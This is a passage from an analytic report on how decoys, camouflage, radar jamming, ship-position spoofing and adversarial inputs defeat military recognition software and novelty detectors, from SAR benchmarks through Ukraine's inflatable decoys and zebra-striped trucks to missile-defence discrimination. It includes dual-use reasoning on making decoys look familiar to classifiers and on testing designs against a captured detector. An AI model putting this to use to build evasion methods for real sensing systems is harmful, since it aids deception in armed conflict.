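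Pretraining on radar images did not remove the problem. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 16.8% on the new scenes. When the vehicles were removed from images of familiar scenes, it still named 67.5% of the missing vehicles correctly, compared with 63.3% for a network pretrained on photographs. Shaya suggests that SARATR-X's training teaches it the texture of terrain especially well, but did not test this.

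If a network is wrong 77% of the time in a new scene, few useful answers are lost to false alarms there. But the operator still can't tell from an alarm whether the vehicle is new or a familiar one in a new place.

Shaya also measured the effect of angle on ATRNet-STAR, keeping the number of training images constant. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Adding training angles did not help unless one of them was closer to the test angle.

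Real reference libraries usually cover some vehicles from more angles than others. Shaya imitated this by giving most types training images at the test angle and leaving a few without. At a 45° gap, accuracy for those few was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at the test angle. The classifier assigned most of their images to types that did have training images at that angle. Presumably, a vehicle's radar image often resembles that of a different vehicle at the same angle more than that of the same vehicle at another angle. If so, a new type of vehicle seen from a well-covered angle would also tend to resemble a known type, which is when a detector is most likely to accept it as known.

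### What the tests leave out

None of these studies tested a detector on a decoy. The held-out objects are real vehicles and, apart from close relatives such as the BTR-60 and BTR-70, were not designed to resemble one another. MSTAR does include an artificial target, but it is a reference object made of simple geometric shapes for studying how radar waves scatter. A crude decoy could be easier to detect than a held-out vehicle, but a good one should be harder, and these figures don't show by how much.

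Camouflage is also missing from these datasets. Researchers using MSTAR have imitated hidden vehicles by setting parts of an image to zero, but Liu and colleagues show that this does not look like real obstruction on radar. ATRNet-STAR includes real obstruction by trees and buildings, but this differs from camouflage because a crew hiding a vehicle under netting chooses what to cover.

The tests also leave out most of the clutter a working system encounters. Someone had already found and cropped each vehicle. In the field, the first stage of recognition also passes along rocks, sheds and wrecks that it mistakes for targets. A novelty detector would have to reject these too, and they may far outnumber the new vehicles.

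Finally, the test images are fixed, while a real opponent could adapt to the detector. Zhou and colleagues say a usable system must withstand jamming and deliberately altered inputs as well as new types of target. An opponent who captured or copied a detector could test decoy designs on it and field only those it accepted. The detector's average performance on randomly chosen vehicles would then matter less than its weakest point, and just swapping the known and unknown halves of MSTAR pushed one detector from 91% to below chance.

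## Why can a good decoy pass as familiar?

A decoy launcher looks like a real launcher because someone studied the real one and copied what an enemy sensor would record. If the copy is good enough, its readings fall among those of real launchers, and a novelty detector has no basis for flagging it. The novel objects in the benchmarks resemble familiar ones, but nobody designed them to fool a detector. A fur seal looks like a sea lion because the animals are related, and the BTR-70 looks like the BTR-60 because engineers developed it from the earlier vehicle.

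Decoys are only one source of such confusion. The table lists four situations and the mistake that each invites.

| Situation | Example | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless object made to look like a threat | An inflatable rocket launcher | Attacking something worthless |
| A threat made to look harmless | A warhead disguised as a decoy | Ignoring a real danger |
| A new threat that resembles an older one | A missile developed from an earlier type | Expecting it to behave like the older type |
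| A known threat altered to resemble nothing known | A truck painted in zebra stripes | Failing to recognise a familiar threat |

A novelty detector is most useful against the striped truck, the only object in the table deliberately made to look unfamiliar. The inflatable launcher and the disguised warhead imitate things the system already knows. A new missile may unintentionally resemble a known one because its designers started from an older model.

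Even a correct alarm means only that the object doesn't match the training data, which is true of both a badly made decoy and a repainted truck. The operator can't decide how to respond from the alarm alone, because treating every alarm the same way would mean either ignoring the truck or attacking the decoy.

### What the maker controls

US military doctrine defines a decoy as an imitation intended to deceive an enemy's surveillance devices or mislead the enemy's evaluation of what those devices report. Robitaille (2025) quotes this definition in a paper for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, and adds that a convincing decoy has to look like the real object to each kind of sensor, including cameras, heat sensors and radar.

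A decoy maker can ignore anything the enemy's sensors don't measure. The aim is in effect to make the readings from real and fake objects overlap more, which limits how well any detector can tell them apart.

Some clues that an object is a decoy come from its surroundings. According to Robitaille, during the 1999 Kosovo war the Serbian army placed some decoys, including inflatable bridges, where there were no roads or other infrastructure, which made them less believable. Software that scores a picture cropped tightly around the bridge would miss that clue.

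A decoy can even look more familiar than the real thing. Suppose a sensor reports two independent features. Real launchers vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature, because some are dirty, damaged or carrying different loads. Decoys from a single factory have the same average but half the standard deviation. If the detector uses Mahalanobis distance from that average, it ranks a random decoy as less familiar than a random real launcher only 20% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An engineer who knew about these decoys could reverse the score, but the detector would then accept objects that look nothing like a launcher.

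A maker with a captured or copied detector can also test designs on it. If the detector catches 90% of designs on average and the maker tries 20 independent ones, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass as familiar, and the maker will build that one. The maker needs the detector or a close imitation to do this, and an army would try to keep both out of reach. Benchmarks don't select inputs by whether they get past the detector.

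Engineers who have recordings of a decoy can add it to the training data as its own class. The decoy is then no longer a novelty, and the useful measure is how often the classifier confuses it with the real object. The new class helps only against that design and similar ones, so the maker can respond by changing the design. Engineers also need to know which objects were fake before they can label the recordings, and that is much easier to find out for a burst balloon in a field than for an object in space.

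### Inflatable and wooden equipment in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both use dummy equipment on the battlefield, and the public evidence of deception is about people being deceived. Russian videos have repeatedly shown drones striking what look like valuable Ukrainian weapons. In one, the apparent M270 rocket launcher was an inflatable copy, according to Litnarovych's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine*, which relays a January 2026 report by the British broadcaster BFBS Forces News. Litnarovych writes for an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government, and the account draws on the copy's designer, Viktor Talanov, so both have reasons to advertise the success.

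The video shows that someone chose to strike the copy, but not that they believed it was real. Sandboxx (2023), a military news site, attributes the success of such simple decoys partly to poor human eyesight at a distance and partly to the risk of holding fire. If a drone costs $20,000 and destroying a real launcher is worth $2 million to the attacker, attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the launcher is real exceeds 1%. A detector that lowered the operator's estimate of that chance from 90% to 10% would not change the decision unless drones were scarce.

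An attack on a decoy can cost the defender very little. Sandboxx reports that the Ukrainian company Metinvest makes imitation weapons from materials such as plywood and piping for about $1,000 each, while inflatable ones can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Talanov claims that decoys also help when the operator suspects one, because doubt slows the decision to attack.

Strike videos also give a biased picture of how often decoys work, because a decoy that an operator recognised and ignored produces no video of an explosion. Some footage does show recognised decoys, but it doesn't provide a success rate either. In 2023, for example, Ukraine released drone footage of what looked like Russian T-72 tanks under branches, but their puffy, rounded edges showed that they were inflatables.

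Older military studies compared results with and without deception. Robitaille cites US research from the 1980s and 1990s that found camouflage, concealment and decoys together greatly reduced attacks on correct targets. In a NATO exercise in 1987, a decoy misled a helicopter pilot from 200 metres away. The helicopter carried nothing like today's recognition software, so the decoy misled only a human observer.

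Writers confidently claim both that automated recognition software can tell decoys from real equipment and that decoys can mislead it. Robitaille asserts that AI image recognition keeps getting better at telling real equipment from copies, and that radar recognition software can separate the two, but reports no test of either against decoys in use. The opposite claim is no better supported.

*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026), published in October by the defence magazine War on the Rocks, describes a ruse from January 2025. Maurin, who was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, made a fake radio call, pretending to be in a nearby trench and asking for help. About two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker with an unarmed third person and checking the trench. Maurin concluded that Russian soldiers held the position and had acted on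 the intercepted call.

He therefore argues that armies should now try to deceive the whole automated chain that senses, classifies and decides, as well as the enemy commander. But he describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he had a commercial reason to claim more.

He expects a false signature to work best when the enemy first meets it, because a system trained on confirmed examples will recognize a fake it has already learned. He also suggests that a failed decoy could still take up some of the software's capacity or an analyst's time before rejection. He calls both ideas hypotheses. His best-documented example, the unarmed drones that Russia sends among armed ones, shows that decoys can use up expensive interceptors, but not that they have fooled a trained classifier.

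### Zebra stripes on Russian trucks

Photographs of Russian military trucks painted with black-and-white stripes began to appear in late May 2026. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported one such truck on 30 May, according to United24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. The pattern resembles "dazzle" camouflage, which navies used in the First World War to make a ship's speed and direction harder to judge.

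The paint is probably a response to a campaign of Ukrainian drone strikes on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article, quotes a Russian military blogger who calls the paint an attempt to confuse the drones' guidance systems. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, thinks the aim is "almost certainly" to complicate targeting. Newdick's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (2026) says only that the paint appears designed to confuse machine vision.

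In *Zebra Trucks*, an article by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint might work by pushing vehicles "out of distribution", so that they no longer resemble the classifier's training images. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, said in the same article that recognition software learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels. For Russian vehicles, the obvious cues include green paint and the letter Z.

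The paint causes a covariate shift, not a semantic one, so an ideal system would still recognise the truck. A real system could fail in two ways. The software that searches the video might not mark the truck as an object, so a novelty detector attached to the classifier would have nothing to score and the operator would get no warning. Or the software might mark the truck but fail to identify it. An alarm could then send the picture to a person, and the paint would have drawn attention to the truck it was meant to protect. Humphreys says a human can easily see through the disguise.

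Engineers can't simply loosen the software's definition of a target, as De Cubber's other example shows. A system trained to find military buses should not label school buses as military. A narrow definition protects civilians on roads they share with soldiers, but it also makes it easier to evade the system by repainting a vehicle.

Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Engineers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and the army could then change the pattern, forcing them to retrain it again. RFE/RL also shows a truck with a swirling design unlike the earlier stripes. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, said that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but he gave no specifics. Retraining might even make striped trucks easier to identify as military, since few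 civilian trucks near the front are likely to have stripes.

Several Ukrainian commentators doubt that the paint does anything. Defense Express, as quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian news report, argues that the stripes will have little effect on a human drone operator, who might not notice them through a thermal camera. This objection is serious because paint can change a truck's colours without changing its heat pattern. If the drone's software also works on thermal images, the truck may look much the same to it as before.

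Another, weaker objection appears in *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*, a Russian-language report from the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. It relays the view that dazzle paint makes almost no sense against machine vision because it was meant to defeat optical rangefinders aimed at large, distant ships. This shows only that the stripes can't work for their original reason, and Humphreys's argument doesn't depend on that reason. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a post from his group, the Radionavigation Lab, says that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in the training data, so an AI may not recognise them.

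None of these accounts gives a detection rate for striped and plain trucks. It would be easy to compare them by filming the same truck before and after painting, at the same distances and with the same cameras, and counting how often the software finds it. Ukraine's drone developers may already have done this but would have good reason not to publish the result.

The effect on strikes also depends on what the software does in a drone. The Brave1 spokesman says a human always authorises an attack. The US-made Hornet drone, used in this campaign, reportedly lets an operator choose an object that AI may have flagged, then flies itself into it. An operator watching one video feed might notice a striped truck without help, but an operator supervising several drones would depend more on the software and could miss a truck it failed to flag.

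In an earlier case, images from 2023 showed Russian military aircraft with car tyres laid across their wings. The following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying an aircraft once tyres cover its wings. In the remarks that RFE/RL quotes, she gave no figures and did not describe a particular attack that failed. Still, she was an official describing how models respond, while most of the discussion of striped trucks relies on inferences from how models learn.

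### Warheads and decoys in space

In missile defence, defenders have far less information for identifying decoys. After its engines stop, an intercontinental missile releases its warhead, which coasts through space. This "midcourse" phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States, according to the American Physical Society's 2025 study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*. The warhead travels with the used rocket stage, smaller debris and any decoys. Picking out the warhead is called discrimination.

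On Earth, a defender could learn a lot from how quickly each object slows down in the air. Drag causes a deceleration of

$$a_{\text{drag}}=\frac{\rho v^2 C_d A}{2m}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the object's speed, $C_d$ a number that depends on its shape, $A$ its frontal area and $m$ its mass. Of two objects with the same shape, size and speed, one with a hundredth of the mass slows down a hundred times as quickly. In space, however, $\rho$ is practically zero. Gravity accelerates light and heavy objects equally, so they follow the same path, and the path no longer reveals their mass.

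Re-entry into the atmosphere would expose lightweight decoys, but the American Physical Society estimates that the air would strip them away only in about the last 10 seconds before the warhead explodes. An interceptor could use that information only if it were already close to the target. A system meant to protect the whole country has to choose its target earlier, using differences in heat, radar reflection and motion.

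The United States relies on the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each carries a "kill vehicle" that destroys the chosen object by steering into it. The kill vehicle compares its infrared sensor data with stored information about how the warhead should look, and also uses any information it receives from the ground.

The sensor detects the objects only about a minute before the collision, and they look like points of light until the last few seconds. Until then, it can record how bright each point is and how its brightness changes, but not its shape. If a decoy and a warhead produce the same light over that period, only another sensor, such as radar on the ground, could tell them apart.

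### The case against the defence

*Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000) makes the best-known public argument that discrimination would fail. It assessed the missile defence design that the US government was considering before the system was built. Eleven physicists and engineers wrote it using only published information, in a study organised by the Union of Concerned Scientists and a security programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They concluded that any country able to deploy a long-range missile could also deploy countermeasures that would defeat the system.

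Three kinds of decoy create different problems for an observer. A *replica* decoy looks like the warhead, so the defender sees too many plausible targets. *Signature diversity* makes the objects look different from one another, so the warhead no longer stands out. *Anti-simulation* disguises the warhead as a decoy, so a defender looking for something that resembles a bare warhead may not find one.

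A novelty detector would do badly against all three because its alarms would not identify the object to hit. It would accept good replicas as familiar. With signature diversity, it might flag nearly every object, including the warhead. With anti-simulation, it might accept the disguised warhead as a known kind of decoy, or flag it along with everything else.

In the Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*, a panel member states the premise of this argument, that a country's skill with countermeasures would be consistent with its skill with missiles. This is plausible, since an intercontinental missile is hard to build. But to make a decoy look right to American sensors, a country also has to know what those sensors measure, and if it rarely tests its missiles, it may not find out whether its decoys work. The American Physical Society accepts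 that some look-alike decoys might need flight tests.

Public information about actual decoys only partly answers this question. The US Congressional Research Service says that US competitors have developed missiles with decoys and jammers. In June 2024 North Korea claimed to have tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy, but South Korean video indicated that the test probably failed. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that comprehensive histories of such programmes are rare, no doubt because much of the material is classified.

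The American Physical Society reaches much the same conclusion as the 2000 study. It expects discrimination to remain unsolved even if a new interceptor fixes other faults in the system. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Steve Fetter worked on both reports and the later one cites the earlier for its claim that decoys can mimic a warhead. The later report also has more independent support. In 2011 the Pentagon's Defense Science Board wrote that the importance of midcourse discrimination "cannot be overemphasized", and in 2012 the US National Academies called it the most formidable challenge for this kind of defence.

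Defenders who can't reliably tell warheads from decoys quickly use up their interceptors. The American Physical Society says that defenders would fire four or five interceptors at each object they could not rule out, so 44 interceptors are enough for 8 to 11 objects. If a single missile released one warhead and 30 convincing decoys, and the defenders correctly dismissed 20 of the decoys, firing four interceptors at each of the 11 remaining objects would use all 44. Extra shots at an object help if one interceptor has a random fault, but not if the object is a decoy.

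Rejecting more objects as decoys saves interceptors but raises the risk of dismissing a real warhead. If ten missiles each carried one warhead and the defenders used the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of real warheads, they would have a 40% chance of dismissing at least one, assuming independent errors. A 5% error rate may be tolerable for sorting photographs, but it is far more dangerous in missile defense because a single nuclear warhead can destroy much of a city.

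The public has learned little about good decoys from flight tests. Between 1999 and the American Physical Society's 2025 edition, the system hit its target in 11 of 20 intercept tests. When those tests included decoys, the testers made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. This is like testing a novelty detector only on inputs very unlike its training data. As of 2021, no flight test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures.

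### Is discrimination improving?

Officials have promised better discrimination for at least ten years. The Missile Defense Agency said in its *Fiscal Year 2017 Budget Overview* (2016) that it would develop and test new software for this purpose. Its director told Congress in April 2016 that one planned software version would include further discrimination upgrades, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*.

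More recent progress has come mainly from sensors. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a fiscal year 2025 assessment by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), describes a June 2025 test of the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska. The radar tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile and passed its data to the interceptor system, which simulated an interception. Evaluators also used simulations to assess Advanced Object Classification, an upgrade to a second Alaskan radar. Developers are working on a Discriminating Space Sensor to follow objects and tell them apart in all phases of flight.

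These are real additions, but not yet evidence that the system can identify a good decoy. DOT&E's summary of the June test covers finding the target, tracking it and reporting the data, but does not mention distinguishing it from decoys. The American Physical Society expects the new radar to watch several missiles for long periods, which an older sea-based radar cannot do because its field of view is narrow. But the new radar measures distance and direction less precisely than the older one because it uses a longer wavelength.

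According to DOT&E, the interceptor system has shown that it can defend the United States against a small number of missiles "employing simple countermeasures" if all its sensors are available. The American Physical Society quotes nearly the same sentence from the previous year's assessment and accepts that the system may provide some protection against the simplest threats. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which countermeasures an attacker would use. The official claim may be enough if North Korea has only crude decoys, but it doesn't cover good ones.

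DOT&E has warned every year since fiscal 2021 that adversaries develop new threats faster than the United States develops the targets and computer models for its tests. It also recommends further work on "parametric" targets, which would let testers vary a threat's characteristics quickly and methodically. With such targets, testers could measure how closely a decoy must resemble a warhead before the system fails to tell them apart. They cannot measure this with the existing tests because the decoys differ too much from the target in brightness.

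Success against shorter-range missiles doesn't fill the gap either. In April 2024, Israel, the United States and their partners intercepted perhaps 60% to 80% of the Iranian ballistic missiles that had not already failed, according to one estimate cited by the American Physical Society. But many of Israel's defences work inside the atmosphere, where drag separates light objects from heavy ones.

Combat might not provide the labelled examples that helped analysts with decoys on the ground. The United States has placed sensors on commercial satellites to observe the flash when an interceptor hits something. According to the American Physical Society, these sensors were not designed to tell whether the object was a warhead or a decoy. They might distinguish a heavy warhead from a light balloon, but it is less clear that they could distinguish one from a piece of the rocket. If they could not,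 the defenders would know that they had hit something but not whether the warhead was still on its way.

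## What if the false target is a signal?

A spoofer can produce the readings of a real target by transmitting a signal, without building a physical decoy. A sensor can then show an aircraft or ship that isn't there. The signal may be an altered copy of the radar's own pulse, or a message in the format that real ships and aircraft use.

A false target can look ordinary to a novelty detector whether it is an object or a signal. A radar measures the delay, direction and change in frequency of a returning pulse, and software infers an object from those measurements. The survey *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) distinguishes two ways to interfere with this process. Noise jamming drowns out the echoes, while deception jamming intercepts the radar's signal, changes it and plays it back.

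A detector should usually flag noise, because it is very different from normal radar returns. A replayed pulse, however, has the radar's own waveform, and since the 1990s jammers have had digital memories that can reproduce it almost perfectly. If the false range and speed are also normal for an aircraft, the reading overlaps with readings from real aircraft, and no rule that scores each reading separately can reliably reject it.

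But a false signal has to imitate an object from one moment to the next and at every receiver, so many defences compare readings instead of scoring each one separately. An inflatable launcher avoids this difficulty because it occupies one place, and every sensor that looks there finds it.

### A small aircraft that imitates a larger one

The US Miniature Air-Launched Decoy (MALD) is a physical object that also emits false signals. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy (MALD)* describes it as a cheap, programmable, uncrewed vehicle that mimics American or allied aircraft to confuse an enemy's air defences. A version called MALD-J can also jam radar. Tabnak's Iranian news article *طعمهای در آسمان؛ MALD-J چگونه رادارها را به اشتباه میاندازد؟* gives its weight as under 300 pounds (136 kg) and its range as about 500 nautical miles (930 km).

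MALD would probably pass a check on position or motion, because something is flying where the radar places it and only its apparent identity is false. Calatrava and colleagues describe such decoys as designed to look more like the protected target than the target itself does. According to *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* (2026), from the technology website BGR, a MALD flying ahead of a stealthy F-35 appears as a full-sized aircraft while the F-35 appears much smaller. A detector trained on the radar returns of ordinary fighters might then rate the decoy as more familiar than the real fighter behind it.

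The evidence that armed forces use MALD is fairly good. On 21 September 2026, the military news site TWZ reported MALD wreckage in Iran, which Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*, call the "clearest evidence yet" that American forces are using these decoys there. An earlier TWZ article, *Evidence Of ADM-160 Miniature Air-Launched Decoy Use By Ukraine Emerges*, says an image "strongly suggests" that Ukraine has them too. Tabnak is more cautious about claims of use against Iran. It notes that Reuters reported decoys in the June 2025 US air operation, but says this doesn't prove they included MALD-J.

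Evidence that the decoys work in combat is much weaker. MALD is expendable, so each flight should end in wreckage whether or not it fooled anyone, and the wreckage alone can't show how Iranian radar software labelled the decoy. A crew that shot one down may have believed it was a fighter, or may have been firing at anything they couldn't identify. BGR calls the system "especially effective" ahead of stealthy fighters, but supports this only by explaining how the decoy is meant to work. It also reports that Raytheon, the manufacturer, is restarting production of MALD. That suggests demand, and the buyers may well have test results, but it doesn't show how often the decoy succeeds.

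Recordings of the radar tracks, with the label the software or crew gave each one, would be much better evidence. Even those would need careful interpretation, because a decoy can be useful without being mislabelled. Tabnak notes that a few seconds or minutes spent following a false track can help the real aircraft. A novelty alarm might not save that time, since an unfamiliar track could also be a new missile.

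### Ships and aircraft that report their own positions

A false target doesn't always require an imitation echo. Large ships and most airliners broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio, and a receiver on shore displays whatever the message contains, even if it is false.

A false report can show a cargo ship on a normal shipping route at a normal speed. Nothing in the message is unusual, because real ships send thousands like it. If false reports had exactly the same distribution as real ones, no detector that reads one message at a time could do better than guessing.

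False ship positions have two causes. Someone may transmit a report for a ship that is elsewhere or doesn't exist. Or a real ship may transmit the wrong position because its satellite navigation receiver has accepted counterfeit signals. Calatrava and colleagues liken this to deception jamming of radar. Software that recognises individual radio transmitters might catch the first kind, since the report comes from an unfamiliar radio, but it would accept the second because the ship's own radio sent the report.

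Comparing a ship's position reports over time can expose some false ones. Two reports sent half an hour apart may each look normal but give positions 30 nautical miles apart, which would require a speed of 60 knots, far faster than any cargo ship can travel. If the reported motion is plausible, the operator needs an independent measurement, such as a coastal radar echo at the reported position. A missing echo suggests a false report only if the radar can normally detect a ship of that size there.

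### Comparing pulses and receivers

Radar operators can learn more from comparing signals over time if they vary the pulses they send. A real echo matches the latest pulse, but a jammer's replay of an earlier pulse does not. The variation has to remain unpredictable. It can also make real targets harder to find, because radars normally combine echoes from many similar pulses, and standard processing produces stronger false peaks when the pulses differ.

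Tracking software also checks how a target moves. One method, multiple hypothesis tracking, keeps several explanations of the incoming readings and drops those that don't fit a target's expected motion. Calatrava and colleagues note that this filtering assumes it is known how the target moves and what type of deception is present. If a false track moves like a real aircraft, the software needs other signal features to reject it.

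Receivers in different places provide a separate check. Suppose three radars stand in a line, 10 km apart, with an aircraft 30 km in front of the middle one. The true distances are 31.6, 30.0 and 31.6 km. If a false signal adds 5 km to each radar's reading, the readings become 36.6, 35.0 and 36.6 km. But an object 35.0 km from the middle radar and equally far from the outer two would be 36.4 km from each of those, so no single position fits all three readings.

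The mismatch in this example is only about 220 metres. Small errors in the radars' recorded positions or clocks could hide it, or create a similar mismatch for a real aircraft. With 50 km between neighbouring radars, the mismatch would be about 2.3 km and much easier to notice.

Comparing the signals at widely separated receivers can also reveal a false target. A real aircraft reflects radar waves differently in different directions, so its echoes vary almost independently from one receiver to another. A single jammer sends much the same signal to all of them, so echoes that rise and fall together suggest a false target.

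*Cooperative Anti-Deception Jamming in a Distributed Multiple-Radar System under Registration Errors* (Zhao, Yi and Liu, 2022) applies this idea to radars that are not perfectly aligned. Misalignment can make the software compare a target in one radar's data with empty space in another's. The method estimates the target's signal from an area of uncertainty in each radar's data, then uses the correlation between those signals to tell real targets from false ones. It assumes engineers already know the alignment error, which may be hard to ensure on moving platforms.

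An idealised calculation shows how a correlation test can work. Suppose two receivers each record 16 samples, and the echoes of a real aircraft vary independently between them, following a bell curve. On a scale from 0 to 1, the measured correlation exceeds a threshold $t$ with probability

$$P(\text{real aircraft flagged})=(1-t^2)^{15}$$

A threshold of 0.43 therefore flags about 5% of real aircraft by mistake. If a jammer's signal is ten times as strong as the noise, the expected correlation between receivers is about 0.91, well above the threshold. If signal and noise are equally strong, the expected correlation is only about 0.5, so random variation will put some false targets below the threshold.

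This test is a kind of novelty detector, because engineers set its threshold from real aircraft alone and need no examples of false signals. The detectors for photographs did poorly partly because nobody could tell in advance which features would reveal a novel object. With separated radars, engineers can use physics to choose a feature, the similarity of the signals across receivers. A new waveform from a single jammer would still tend to reach all the receivers in similar form, so the test could catch it even if nobody had recorded it.

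Coordinated deception weakens that protection. According to Calatrava and colleagues, recent cooperative techniques can present several radars with false targets whose positions agree, so separation alone is not enough to distinguish real targets from false ones. One proposed countermeasure adds passive radars, which listen without transmitting, and combines their estimates with those of the other radars.

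### Known deception and new deception

Many other tests look for kinds of deception that engineers already know. A common one, the generalised likelihood ratio test, compares how well two models explain the received signal $r$:

$$\Lambda(r)=\frac{\max_{\theta_1}\,p(r\mid\text{jamming},\theta_1)}{\max_{\theta_0}\,p(r\mid\text{no jamming},\theta_0)}$$

Engineers write both models, and the software fills in unknown quantities $\theta$, such as signal strength, with the values that fit best. A high ratio indicates jamming. Unlike generative novelty detectors, the test uses a model of the unwanted data as well as of the normal data. It can detect a false signal of unfamiliar strength if the model allows for it, but it may miss one with a structure that the engineers left out.

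Neural networks in this field often classify jamming by type. Calatrava and colleagues say that these networks typically output a probability for each potential type, which removes the need to choose a threshold. Like any softmax classifier, such a network cannot label a signal as none of the known types. If "no jamming" is among the labels, the network may give that label to a new type of jamming, and the operator then gets no warning.

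According to the survey, these networks commonly need a great deal of training data and can overfit to the simulation that produced it. Both problems apply to a 2022 network that learned to separate real and false targets using signals from several receivers. A high score on fresh signals from the same simulation would therefore be poor evidence that a network can handle a new type of deception, or even a familiar type from a real jammer.

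Newer designs have not obviously changed this. Calatrava and colleagues describe a burst of work on transformers, networks good at finding relationships within long sequences. One system combines a transformer with a diffusion model and improves recognition when the jamming is weak compared with the noise. Another uses several radars to classify the jamming and estimate the properties of the false targets. These advances in recognising known types of deception do not necessarily improve the rejection of unknown ones. The survey suggests further research on more realistic models of jammers and wider use of AI, but not on rejecting types missing from training.

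Researchers could measure that by holding out one type of deception, as they did with vehicle types in radar images. They should repeat the test with each type left out in turn, because some types presumably resemble real echoes much more closely than others.

### Inputs optimised to pass

An opponent can also adjust an input until a novelty detector scores it as familiar. The practical limits are clearer for attacks on ordinary classifiers, which Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, assessed for the US Defense Department. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, they imagine an enemy trying to hide a valuable object from software that searches camera images, radar images and intercepted signals. They leave attempts to create false targets for later work, so their conclusions apply only indirectly to spoofing.

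To find out how much the attacker needs to know, the researchers trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and altered the dataset's test images to cause errors. The network labelled 73% of the unaltered images correctly.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy on altered images (%) |
|---|---|
| The complete network | 8 |
| Its training data and design | 10 |
| Its training data only | 16 |
| Its design only | 15 |
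| Neither | 18 |

Even the attacker who knew neither the data nor the design did almost as much damage as the one with the complete network. When the team also blurred this attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor, accuracy on the altered images was still only 20%. But the network was weak to begin with, and Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary between systems.

The RAND team nevertheless concludes that attacks designed to hide objects are less of a risk to the Defense Department than academic research implies. In the experiment, the attacker could edit the images themselves. A real attacker would usually have to break into the military network to do that, and could do more harm with that access in other ways. The alternative is to change the object itself with paint, stickers or reflective surfaces. Such attacks also require a lot of knowledge about the target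 system, and simpler ways of hiding are often cheaper and more effective.

Defenders can also respond with a software patch. Once they notice an attack, they may need days or weeks to develop the patch, which they can then install within hours. But noticing the attack can depend on luck, how often people check the results, or statistical alerts. The team also considered splitting the training data to make several networks, so that defenders could replace the one in use if its details leaked. Each network would then learn from less data, and the team judges that splitting the data generally does more harm than good.

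Some of these obstacles are probably smaller for false signals. A spoofer already controls part of what the receiver records, so they don't need to paint or rebuild anything. But they still have to learn how the detector scores signals. Where several radars compare their readings, the false signals would also have to look real at all of them at once.

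## What happens when a new missile resembles an old one?

A new missile can resemble an older one without any attempt to deceive, because engineers often reuse an older missile's motors, body and flight path. A classifier will then probably label it as the older missile with high confidence. This is an inference from how classifiers behave in other settings, since there appears to be no public test of a missile-warning classifier on a new missile type.

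Warning satellites detect a rocket's hot exhaust, and radars measure its position and speed. Early in flight, acceleration depends mainly on thrust and weight. A new missile that uses its predecessor's first-stage motor and weighs about the same therefore climbs in much the same way and produces similar exhaust. Its new parts, such as the warheads, may hardly affect these early measurements.

Neural networks can make such mistakes with high confidence. In *An Empirical Study of Open-Set Gesture Recognition on WiFi BVP Features*, researchers trained a network to recognize five of six hand gestures from their effect on Wi-Fi signals, then gave it samples of the sixth. They repeated this with each gesture left out in turn. Depending on the gesture, the network gave 49.7% to 74.3% of the unknown samples a known label with a softmax probability above 0.8.

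Inputs that look nothing like the training data can give a clearer sign that they are new. *Uncovering drone intentions using control physics informed machine learning* describes a classifier that sorts drone flight paths into four kinds. When it received a completely different path, it spread its probability almost evenly over the four labels. A new missile developed from a known one is less likely to produce such an even spread.

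### What people called the Oreshnik

On 21 November 2024 Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a missile later known as the Oreshnik. President Zelenskyy first suggested that the missile had the characteristics of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), according to the US public radio network Michigan Public (2024). Anonymous US officials then said it was a medium- or intermediate-range missile.

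The War Zone's *Russia’s Experimental Ballistic Missile Used To Strike Ukraine* (2024) quotes the Pentagon's confirmation later that day, in which deputy press secretary Sabrina Singh called the missile "an experimental intermediate-range ballistic missile" based on Russia's RS-26 Rubezh, which she described as an ICBM. President Putin used a Russian term meaning "medium-range", but the Kyiv Post reports that Russian military experts considered "intermediate-range" the right English equivalent.

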